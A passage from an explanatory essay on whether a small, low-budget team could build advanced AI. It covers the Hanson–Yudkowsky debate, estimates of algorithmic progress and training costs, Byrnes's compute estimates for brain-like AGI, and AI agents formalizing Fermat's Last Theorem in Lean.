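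The comparison with chimpanzees is much stronger. Yudkowsky pointed out that our ancestors separated from theirs only about five million years ago, which left little time for complicated new parts to evolve, and that the two brains have almost the same areas. So a modest change seems to have made an enormous difference. Hanson replied that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, and that language and free hands took humans past that point. Yudkowsky then mentioned Kanzi, an ape who picked up human skills as a baby while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi grew up surrounded by human culture but did not learn to do science, so the brain must matter too. Hanson could accept this, because he was asking how many more changes of that size remain to be found, and we can't work that out from one example in the distant past.

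Hanson also gave five reasons to think such insights are rare. Studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements and that ideads with a very wide scope are especially rare, and intelligence has about the widest scope possible. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate without producing large immediate gains, and Hanson thought better ways of spreading innovations were the key each time. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that content was the main obstacle. Most successes in AI had come when computers became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

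These reasons don't rule out a sudden lead, because a system may be useless until every part of it works. Yudkowsky compared this to a phone number, which is useless if only 90% of the digits are right. Hanson accepted that a sudden lead could happen with whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a scanned human brain. An emulation that is almost right does nothing useful, so the team that fixes the last fault would suddenly have a working mind, even though others might have done nearly all the work.

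Secrecy could also help a small team. Yudkowsky told the audience that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. Hanson answered that firms often accept leaks in exchange for hearing other firms' ideas, which is one reason so many move to Silicon Valley. Before the debate the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40, and afterwards they favoured Hanson by 33 to 32. Hanson thought the result probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

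### How their predictions turned out

Hanson did slightly better than Yudkowsky on the predictions that later events have tested. Yudkowsky was right, though, that Cyc was a dead end. He also expected AI to come before brain emulation, while Hanson leaned slightly the other way, and AI is now far ahead.

Hanson was right that AI projects would become more alike and more easily use each other's work. In 2008 almost every project had its own architecture, and Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with the project that made them. Most leading systems now use the Transformer, so an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text. Sharing what models have learned is harder. Developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their parameters, but this generally works only if the models shared the same initial training. Companies mostly train new models from scratch, which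 is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

Hanson also did better on compute. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. That may still be possible in principle, and running a mind takes far less compute than training one. But anyone who relied on his view would have been very surprised by how much of the progress since 2012 came from giving neural networks more compute.

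People still disagree about whether LLMs prove Hanson or Yudkowsky right. Hanson's supporters note that LLMs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits his emphasis on content. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that one fairly simple design learned to do many different things, and Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 was closer to his expectations than to Hanson's. In the debate, he predicted that human-level AI would be general, but he did not clearly predict that a simple architecture would be enough. He had a better example in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying any human games. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow programs to manage without much human content.

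People disagree about how many insights LLMs required. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of small improvements. Others reply that it was mainly GPT-3 with much more compute, and that someone could eventually match it with a simple program containing at most two new ideas. Both may be true, since a finished method can be short even if the first people to build it needed hundreds of adjustments to make it work.

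### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers have tried to answer this question by measuring algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A new method that does as well as an old one with half the compute is a 2× gain. Researchers usually measure an LLM's performance by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

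Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula that other researchers had fitted to the results of training runs:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods increase the effectiveness of each parameter and each piece of text at a steady yearly rate. They fitted about 90 versions of this formula to the evaluations and used one of the best to calculate how quickly the necessary compute had fallen.

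Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000×. But the 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which implies a gain of anywhere from 190× to 17 million× over nine years. No pair of models in the data directly showed a gain of even 10,000×. Developers also increased their compute about a millionfold over the same period, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to that increase.

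They estimated that the Transformer alone produced a gain of about 7×, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. If so, the most famous idea in the field accounts for only about a fifth of the total, counting every doubling equally. The rest seems to have come from a steady supply of smaller improvements, much as Hanson would expect.

Anson Ho, the paper's first author, described its weaknesses in early 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organisation. The method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which he called clearly false. Correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Later estimates have similar problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the gain at four or five times a year when it used Meta's early Llama models to estimate how much compute helps. It had too little data to test whether the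 gain depends on the size of the training run.

### Improvements that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000× gain in efficiency. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the replacements increased the compute needed by a factor of less than two.

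The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results predicted a total gain of 21.7× over an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. When Gundlach and colleagues tested all the changes together, the gain was 7.9×. Even after they included published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, they could explain less than 100× at this small scale.

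They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8× at one level of loss to 29× at a lower one. According to the curves they fitted, the advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, a change in method that saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

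A scale-dependent improvement can look like steady progress when nobody is improving anything. Here is an invented example:

| Year | Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10^20 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10× |
| 2024 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 100× |

The new method is the same in both years, but the apparent gain has grown by about 47% a year because researchers bought more chips. Someone who compared each year's models with the old method could easily conclude that researchers had made a long series of discoveries rather than one.

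Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, at the scale of 2023, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a gain of 352×. Another 3.7× came from correcting, in 2022, a rule that had led developers to make their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. That mistake had wasted more compute as training runs grew. All the other changes in the estimate came to 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains are about 3,360×, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier estimate, which seemed to show a steady supply of small improvements.

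The measured rate also depends heavily on the starting point. If researchers add the same 2× improvement to a series of increasingly large Transformers, the series appears to gain 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but nothing when measured against ordinary Transformers. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that this dependence probably distorts AI companies' own measurements very little, because they are likely to measure progress every few months. It is a much bigger problem for studies that compare today's models with those of ten years ago.

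The extrapolation is shaky, though, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the results to training runs about 100,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at one point fixed, the total ranged from 485× to almost 36,000×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, found the argument persuasive but incomplete, partly because models had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

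If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a small team could test something as important as the Transformer on a small model, see a modest gain or even a loss, and give up on it. A richer laboratory could run the larger test, and would benefit more from the discovery once somebody published it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a very small scale, better methods may have improved efficiency only about 20× in a decade, less than hardware improved.

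### Byrnes's estimate and what it leaves out

Byrnes drew on these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* in February 2026. He thinks the Transformer was a large advance, and that later changes to the core learning method have brought perhaps another 10× improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, less than 1.5× for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× for tricks they left out. In his first version, he estimated the improvement since 2018 at 3× to 5×, but he raised it after readers objected.

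The 10× covers only a small part of what developers have done to improve LLMs. It leaves out the methods that let models handle long texts, which Byrnes considers very important but can't quantify. It also leaves out better data, reinforcement learning (which trains a model by rewarding successful answers or actions), and software that makes better use of particular chips. Byrnes argues that such software can't keep improving efficiency forever, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.

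Data may have mattered more than changes to the model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest scale, newer data brought a gain of 12× and newer designs 3.7×, or about 51% and 24% a year. Meta's work on Llama 3 suggests that such gains in data come from adding one filter after another and testing each. This work favours a large staff, although a small team can use any data that others publish.

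Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into these estimates, because it can greatly improve a model's abilities without improving its prediction of text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss after the main stage of training. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

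Training models to reason at length may be the best recent example of a large insight that put one company ahead. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. On this reading, both companies benefited from the same advance, and OpenAI had it about a year earlier. The data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI coding agents, but OpenAI's lead did not last under either explanation.

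### The laboratories' many small gains

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements he calls compute multipliers. Many are worth about 1.2×, some about 2×, and a very few about 10×. He guessed that their combined effect is now around 4× a year. Eight gains of 1.2× would produce that if they multiplied fully, but the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues measured suggests that a company might need more.

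Byrnes doubts the figure, though he admits that Amodei knows far more about training LLMs than he does. Fourfold progress a year for seven years would come to about 16,000×. He suspects some of the fourfold figure is double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, they have made a real gain of 1.5×. But from the outside, the company appears only to have bought more computing power, and anyone who counts both the new chips and the 1.5× counts part of the gain twice.

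A reader of his post gave some evidence for this. Large training runs used 30% of chip capacity in one 2019 system and about 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so a lot of clever engineering seems to have done little more than keep that share from falling. But the same reader listed more than a dozen newer methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and thought one of them alone gave a gain of about 2×. Gundlach replied that their study covered only the years up to 2023.

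*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), from the coding-agent company Magic, poses a more serious challenge. It reports that one of Magic's models matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of around $500,000. Magic says it had to rely on better methods because it didn't have 100,000 chips, and that it had been compounding its gains for some time. The two models came out in the same year, so a 50× difference is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's 10× for the whole period since 2018, unless most of the difference came from better data. The result also means that a company can build a large advantage in private without one of the biggest computing budgets. However, Magic could compare its model only with open ones, and the leading closed laboratories may have made similar improvements.

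To outsiders, many small gains can look just like a breakthrough. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that, since early 2026, their loss on a fixed sample of code had been falling about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the blogger gw (2026) offered a fairly ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it already had. If gw is right, the sharp change in the curve shows when OpenAI put the improvements into use, but is weak evidence of when its researchers found them or how large each one was.

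### Would another design progress in the same way?

LLMs have needed both large insights and many small improvements. The Transformer was a large insight from eight people, but most of its value appeared only when companies trained much bigger models. Google published it and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3, so the discovery didn't keep Google ahead. Since then developers have found many smaller improvements, especially in data, and companies with large staffs have been best placed to find and combine them. A small team that wants to overtake them with another LLM would have to discover many of these improvements itself, or find something as important as the Transformer and keep it secret.

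Byrnes is more interested in what this history implies for a new kind of AI, and he describes two schools of thought. One is that people who start using a new method quickly get close to the best results possible with their hardware and data. The other is that they could spend thousands of person-years finding improvements that together make the method hundreds or thousands of times more efficient. Christiano put the first view strongly in 2018. He thought that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given a large budget and all the technology of 2017 except its AI, could plausibly come close to the best machine learning of 2017 within three years, or 60 person-years of work.

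Byrnes thinks the history of LLMs supports the first school, though he doesn't consider it strong evidence. He also expects brain-like AGI to need even less refinement than LLMs did. In his view, it would get its abilities without large collections of human writing, so the gains from better data would hardly matter. It would also need little compute to train, so a few researchers could test an idea in far less time than an LLM developer needs for a full training run. Improvements that depend on scale would be less of an obstacle, because the team could test them at full size.

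All of this depends on how an undiscovered algorithm will behave. It might need as much tuning as LLMs have, or learn well only after long and expensive experience. The LLM record contains just one switch from an old architecture to a much better one, so we can't use it to estimate how often such switches occur or how much work usually follows them. If Byrnes is right that the algorithm will be cheap to test, hundreds of other groups could also start improving it once the idea leaked.

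## How much compute a small team needs

Money buys compute faster than it buys any other input, so whether a small team can get enough depends mostly on the price. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion, while three researchers with an unfashionable idea may have a few thousand dollars. Byrnes thinks a few thousand dollars could be enough, because he expects the next kind of AI to need very little compute. The spending of today's leading laboratories doesn't suggest this, but they are building LLMs, which are a different kind of AI from the one he expects.

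### Where a laboratory's compute goes

Published costs often cover only the final training run and leave out earlier experiments and running the model afterwards, which together take far more compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6% going to final runs of models it released. They also looked at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on a video model whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million, and it falls to about 12% if the company's video models are excluded.

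The rest of the spending goes to trial runs of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that are never released. The final run's share of the computation is probably higher than its share of the spending, because chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job.

Running the models costs about as much as developing them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 was split roughly evenly between the two. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year, which it takes to include experiments, and $2.7 billion on running models. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the development budget, they accounted for 5% or 6% of all the compute these companies paid for.

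A team with no customers could avoid most of the compute used to run models. It would still have to run its own model to test it and to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

Experiments are harder to avoid. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago group's tests on a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, did not improve training at that size. Its inventors had tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson concludes that whoever has the most compute has an advantage in finding such methods.

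Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, the Nvidia chip that most of these estimates use as a standard. Needing that many chips is a serious obstacle for a university group, but less of one for a small team with investors. At $2 per chip-hour, using 200 H100s for two weeks costs about $134,000, so a team could run thirty such experiments for about $4 million.

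### The price of a frontier run in 2026

The leading companies don't publish what their final runs cost, but outsiders can make a rough estimate from the amount of arithmetic. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions, about 9.9 × 10^14 for an H100. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The estimate for the main stage of training assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

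The largest training run Epoch AI lists was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, it would take 560 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion. Across the ranges for utilisation and price, the cost would be between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true cost could be higher.

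Epoch AI also finds that the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another year of that growth would raise the cost of a run to more than $5 billion at the same prices, though newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If 60% of that went to development, as in 2025, and a tenth of the development spending went to final runs, Anthropic is spending on final runs at a rate of about $2.4 billion a year, divided among several models. So a frontier run in 2026 probably costs between one and a few billion dollars.

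Safe Superintelligence could pay for a $1 billion training run. But if that run needs another $9 billion of experiments, as OpenAI's 2024 figures suggest, the total would be more than the company has raised. To reach the frontier with an LLM, it would have to spend much less on experiments than OpenAI did, or learn from other people's.

### What DeepSeek-V3's price left out

In December 2024, DeepSeek seemed to have found a much cheaper way to train a model. The final training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Josephson notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, V3's final run cost $5.6 million and Llama's training would have cost $62 million.

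Most of the saving comes from how V3 was designed and trained. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, eleven times as many. The two models trained on about the same amount of text. DeepSeek's engineers also compressed the data that the attention step stores and did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which is faster. Josephson points out that the most valuable of these methods work best in large models, so DeepSeek could hardly have developed them on a few chips.

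The $5.6 million was only the rental value of the chips during the official training of V3. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people who repeated it didn't mention this. The figure also left out salaries, data collection and the cost of owning a cluster. If the final run used the same share of development compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, all the development compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million. A well-funded small team could still easily afford that. Its model would have been excellent for its time, but many companies could match it a year later.

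### Old achievements become cheap

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's AI chips. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, has since written nanochat, a small program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training takes three hours on one machine with eight H100 chips and costs $73, about 600 times less.

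Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* how the 600× might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Software that makes better use of the chips | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in arithmetic per dollar over seven years. Byrnes chose the other figures to be plausible and to multiply to the right total. He had good reason to make data the largest, because OpenAI collected GPT-2's text by following links posted on Reddit, while nanochat learns from a filtered collection of educational pages, and the comparison uses tests of knowledge and reasoning. The $73 doesn't include the work of filtering that text or the seven years of other people's discoveries, both of which Karpathy got free.

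The training compute needed for newer abilities has fallen much faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it finds the first model to reach the score, then each later model that did so with less training compute than any before it. The slope of a line fitted through these models gives the yearly reduction in compute. The median across the scores is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×. The older estimate from Ho and colleagues was about 3×, but it covered earlier years and only text prediction.

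A critic objected that the result depended on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think these models used far more compute than they needed, which would make later models that matched them with less seem like great progress. The estimate's author repeated the calculation without the two models and got 44× for the average and the same 16× for the median, and the critic accepted that they did not explain the result. The critic's other objections are harder to answer. The yearly saving ranges from 2× at one score to about 30,000× at another, which suggests that a few unusual models strongly affect the estimate. Newer developers may also train specifically for the tests. And newer models often reason at length before they answer, so some of the compute has moved from training to use.

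A comparison between two models from one company is easier to interpret. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about 40× a year. The author's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×. Even the critic agreed that 3× is too low for this kind of progress.

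The difference matters a great deal to a team that is waiting for a price to fall. Here is how long it would take for a training run that costs $100 million today:

| Yearly saving | Time until it costs $10 million | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 16× | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times slightly. But a small team may not need to train anything if a larger group gives away a good enough model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. In cybersecurity they are six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

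### Copying from a stronger model

Part of the fall in price comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a model can solve a certain kind of problem only once in a thousand attempts, improving by trial and error takes about a thousand attempts for each success it can learn from. A developer with access to a stronger model can ask it for the solution and train on that, because someone else has already paid for the expensive search.

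Anthropic has said that MiniMax obtained more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $200,000 in total, a tiny fraction of the $141 million MiniMax spent on development compute. Denain and Wu expected followers like MiniMax to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, since they can skip many experiments. MiniMax's share matches this expectation if its video models are included, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right.

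The first team to reach a new level of ability has no stronger model to copy. It can distil its own large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, but it has to train the large model first. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the price of using LLMs. Rates of 16× or 60× a year therefore apply to a team that wants to copy last year's best system. They are a poor guide to the resources needed to be first, and a team that relies on copying could be only months behind without ever being able to lead.

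### Could one gaming card be enough?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a human-level AGI built on the brain's principles, rather than as an LLM, could learn everything from scratch on something like one consumer gaming card, using a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

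That is too much for one card. The RTX 4090, a top gaming card when Byrnes first wrote about this, can do about 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second. If it ran at full speed without a break, it would need nearly eight years. Byrnes also says that one card might take "many months", and that researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. These statements imply different amounts of compute. The table assumes that all the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, which is good for a real training run:

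| Training compute | Compared with GPT-4 | Ten H100s | One RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,000 times less | 2 months | 19 years |
| 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 4,000 times less | 2 weeks | 5 years |
| 8 × 10^20 FLOP | 25,000 times less | 2 days | 9 months |

Training on the single card is therefore practical only if the new method is about 25,000 times cheaper to train than GPT-4 and produces a far more capable system. But Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on using a single card. Renting ten H100s for two months costs around $28,000, which a few researchers could pay from their savings. Even if his estimate were too low by a factor of a hundred, the run would cost $2.8 million, which many start-ups could afford.

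### How much computing the brain does

*Foom & Doom 1* doesn't defend the estimate and refers readers to an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), which is mostly about running an AGI after training. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI at human speed that is as capable as John von Neumann, an exceptionally brilliant mathematician. He assumes that people have already spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

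Byrnes starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, 10^13 to 10^15 times per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for each crossing, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Byrnes thinks 10^14 crossings per second is a reasonable maximum and that one operation for each is enough, since a synapse may do little more than contribute to a simple logical test. His estimate is therefore 10^14 operations per second, close to the card's peak speed.

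Byrnes believes the requirement could be about a hundred times lower, because programmers could implement the brain's learning method directly instead of simulating neurons. Video game emulators show a similar saving. The Super Nintendo's processor ran at about 3 megahertz, and a program that imitated the console perfectly needed a computer running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. Programs that only played the games well enough ran on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. The principle is sound, but Byrnes admits he has not justified the factor of a hundred, and nobody can calculate it before knowing what the algorithm is.

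Memory seems to be less of a problem than one might expect from the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes estimates that everything a brain has learned could be compressed to at most about 100 billion bits. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* raised a more worrying objection. An RTX 4090 reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers, but most of the brain's synapses are inactive at any moment. A program copying this pattern would spend much of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory. The card can read about 10^12 bytes per second, so if each of the 10^14 signals per second needed its own byte, reading them would take a hundred cards. Programmers might be able to rearrange the work to suit the chip. Byrnes expects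 some tasks to be easier on silicon, and he thinks that half the brain's neurons, those in the cerebellum, exist mainly to compensate for slow nerve signals.

Other people have given very different figures. The median estimate of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AGI that matches humans would need 3 × 10^17 operations per second five years after the first one appears, about 3,000 times Byrnes's number. Byrnes suspects many of them were imagining a giant LLM, which might pass Metaculus's test without being able to do von Neumann's work. Yudkowsky guessed that a 1990s home computer might be enough, though he thought people could need a hundred or a thousand years to achieve that. Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a program needs less computing power than an insect's brain to play chess better than any human, and that we don't know how much more efficiently our brains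 do science than chess. If a brain designed for science needed only about as much computing power as a crow's, even a correct estimate for the human brain would be more than an AI needs.

To get from running to training, suppose the AGI needs twenty years of experience, as a person does. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. The prices below assume H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Compute for 20 years | Price |
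|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with the hundredfold reduction | 10^12 | 6 × 10^20 | $900 |
| Carlsmith, lowest | 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | $9,000 |
| Byrnes, without the reduction | 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 | $90,000 |
| Carlsmith, highest | 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | $90 million |
| Metaculus | 3 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^26 | $270 million |

The computation in the first row would take an RTX 4090 about seven months, so Byrnes's "many months" on one card fits his other views only if his unexplained factor of a hundred is about right. His two weeks on ten H100s would require a reduction of only about thirteenfold. That reduction could also come from an AGI needing less experience than a person, since people spend much of their time asleep or distracted. The work would have to split well across the chips, because an AGI that had to go through its twenty years of experience in order could not use all ten at once.

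A well-funded small team could pay for any run in the table. The researchers with a few thousand dollars could afford only the run in the first row, or perhaps the second.

### Why the first version might cost much more

The table is based on the assumption that an artificial brain would learn as efficiently as a real one, which LLMs don't. Byrnes finds that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times higher when he extrapolates from LLMs than when he looks at people, and he has no good explanation for the gap. If brain-like AGI learned as inefficiently as LLMs do, his figure of 10^14 operations per second would imply a training run of about 6 × 10^29 FLOP, more than a thousand times the size of Grok 4's. It might then be too expensive for anyone to train an AGI that could run on one card.

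The gap may exist partly because evolution did some of the work in advance, as Zador argues. Byrnes accepts that the brain has some finely tuned settings, but thinks a small team could find suitable ones by trial and error. He also doubts that people will find a design much more efficient than the brain's. So his estimate depends on programmers roughly matching evolution without the long effort that LLM developers have put into efficiency.

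Greenblatt thinks early versions will be much less efficient than the brain. In his comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he imagines one that, to match the best human experts, needs a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Using Byrnes's figure for the brain, that would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4's training, and would cost about $90 million. Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation of human writing to get useful results sooner. He suggests 10^26 FLOP for this, which would add about $140 million. He thinks somebody with a big cluster would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

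Byrnes answered a similar objection in 2023 by arguing that people run many more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a university group or start-up could well be the first to find an algorithm that learns much faster. That group might then prefer to improve the algorithm on the chips it had rather than adapt it to a giant data centre and persuade someone to pay. He adds in *Foom & Doom 1* that nobody would wait through a year-long training run if a few months of programming could make it much faster, so most of the efficiency gains would come early, before outsiders took an interest. This is a reasonable account of what a group without money would do, but a group with money would have every reason to try a big cluster as soon as the method showed promise, and would need only one leak to learn of the method.

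Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about how much extra compute it takes to go from human level to far beyond it. Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games from scratch, and says that reaching human level was the hard part. Greenblatt estimated from the training record of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more compute. If the same were true of AGI, a team that reached human level for $90,000 would need between $2.7 million and $27 million for the next step. A group living on its savings couldn't afford that, at least until its AGI started earning money.

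Finding the algorithm could cost far more than the final run. If a team had to try a thousand versions at the full 2 × 10^22 FLOP before one worked, the runs would cost $28 million at $28,000 each. Ten H100s would take 160 years to run them one after another, while a thousand H100s would take about a year and a half. Much smaller tests would probably rule out most of the bad ideas, but they could also rule out a good one whose advantage depends on scale.

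## AI agents as engineering staff

A team that wants to try a thousand versions of a learning algorithm needs someone to write them, fix them and interpret the results. Designs with many parts need far more such work. Cyc took 2,000 person-years, and Clune thought combining modules into a general AI might take a team on the scale of the Apollo programme. If AI agents can do most of the engineering, such a design might no longer need a large organisation. The best evidence that they can comes from mathematics, where agents in two 2026 projects wrote millions of lines of interlocking code in less than a month.

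### Two very long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Translating the proof into Lean is an enormous job because mathematicians skip steps that seem obvious and rely on centuries of earlier results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London held a five-year grant to do the translation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

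Claude agents finished the job in 11 days. Anthropic reports that dozens of them worked together, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would cost about $300,000 at $50 per million, roughly what a company might spend on one or two engineers for a year.

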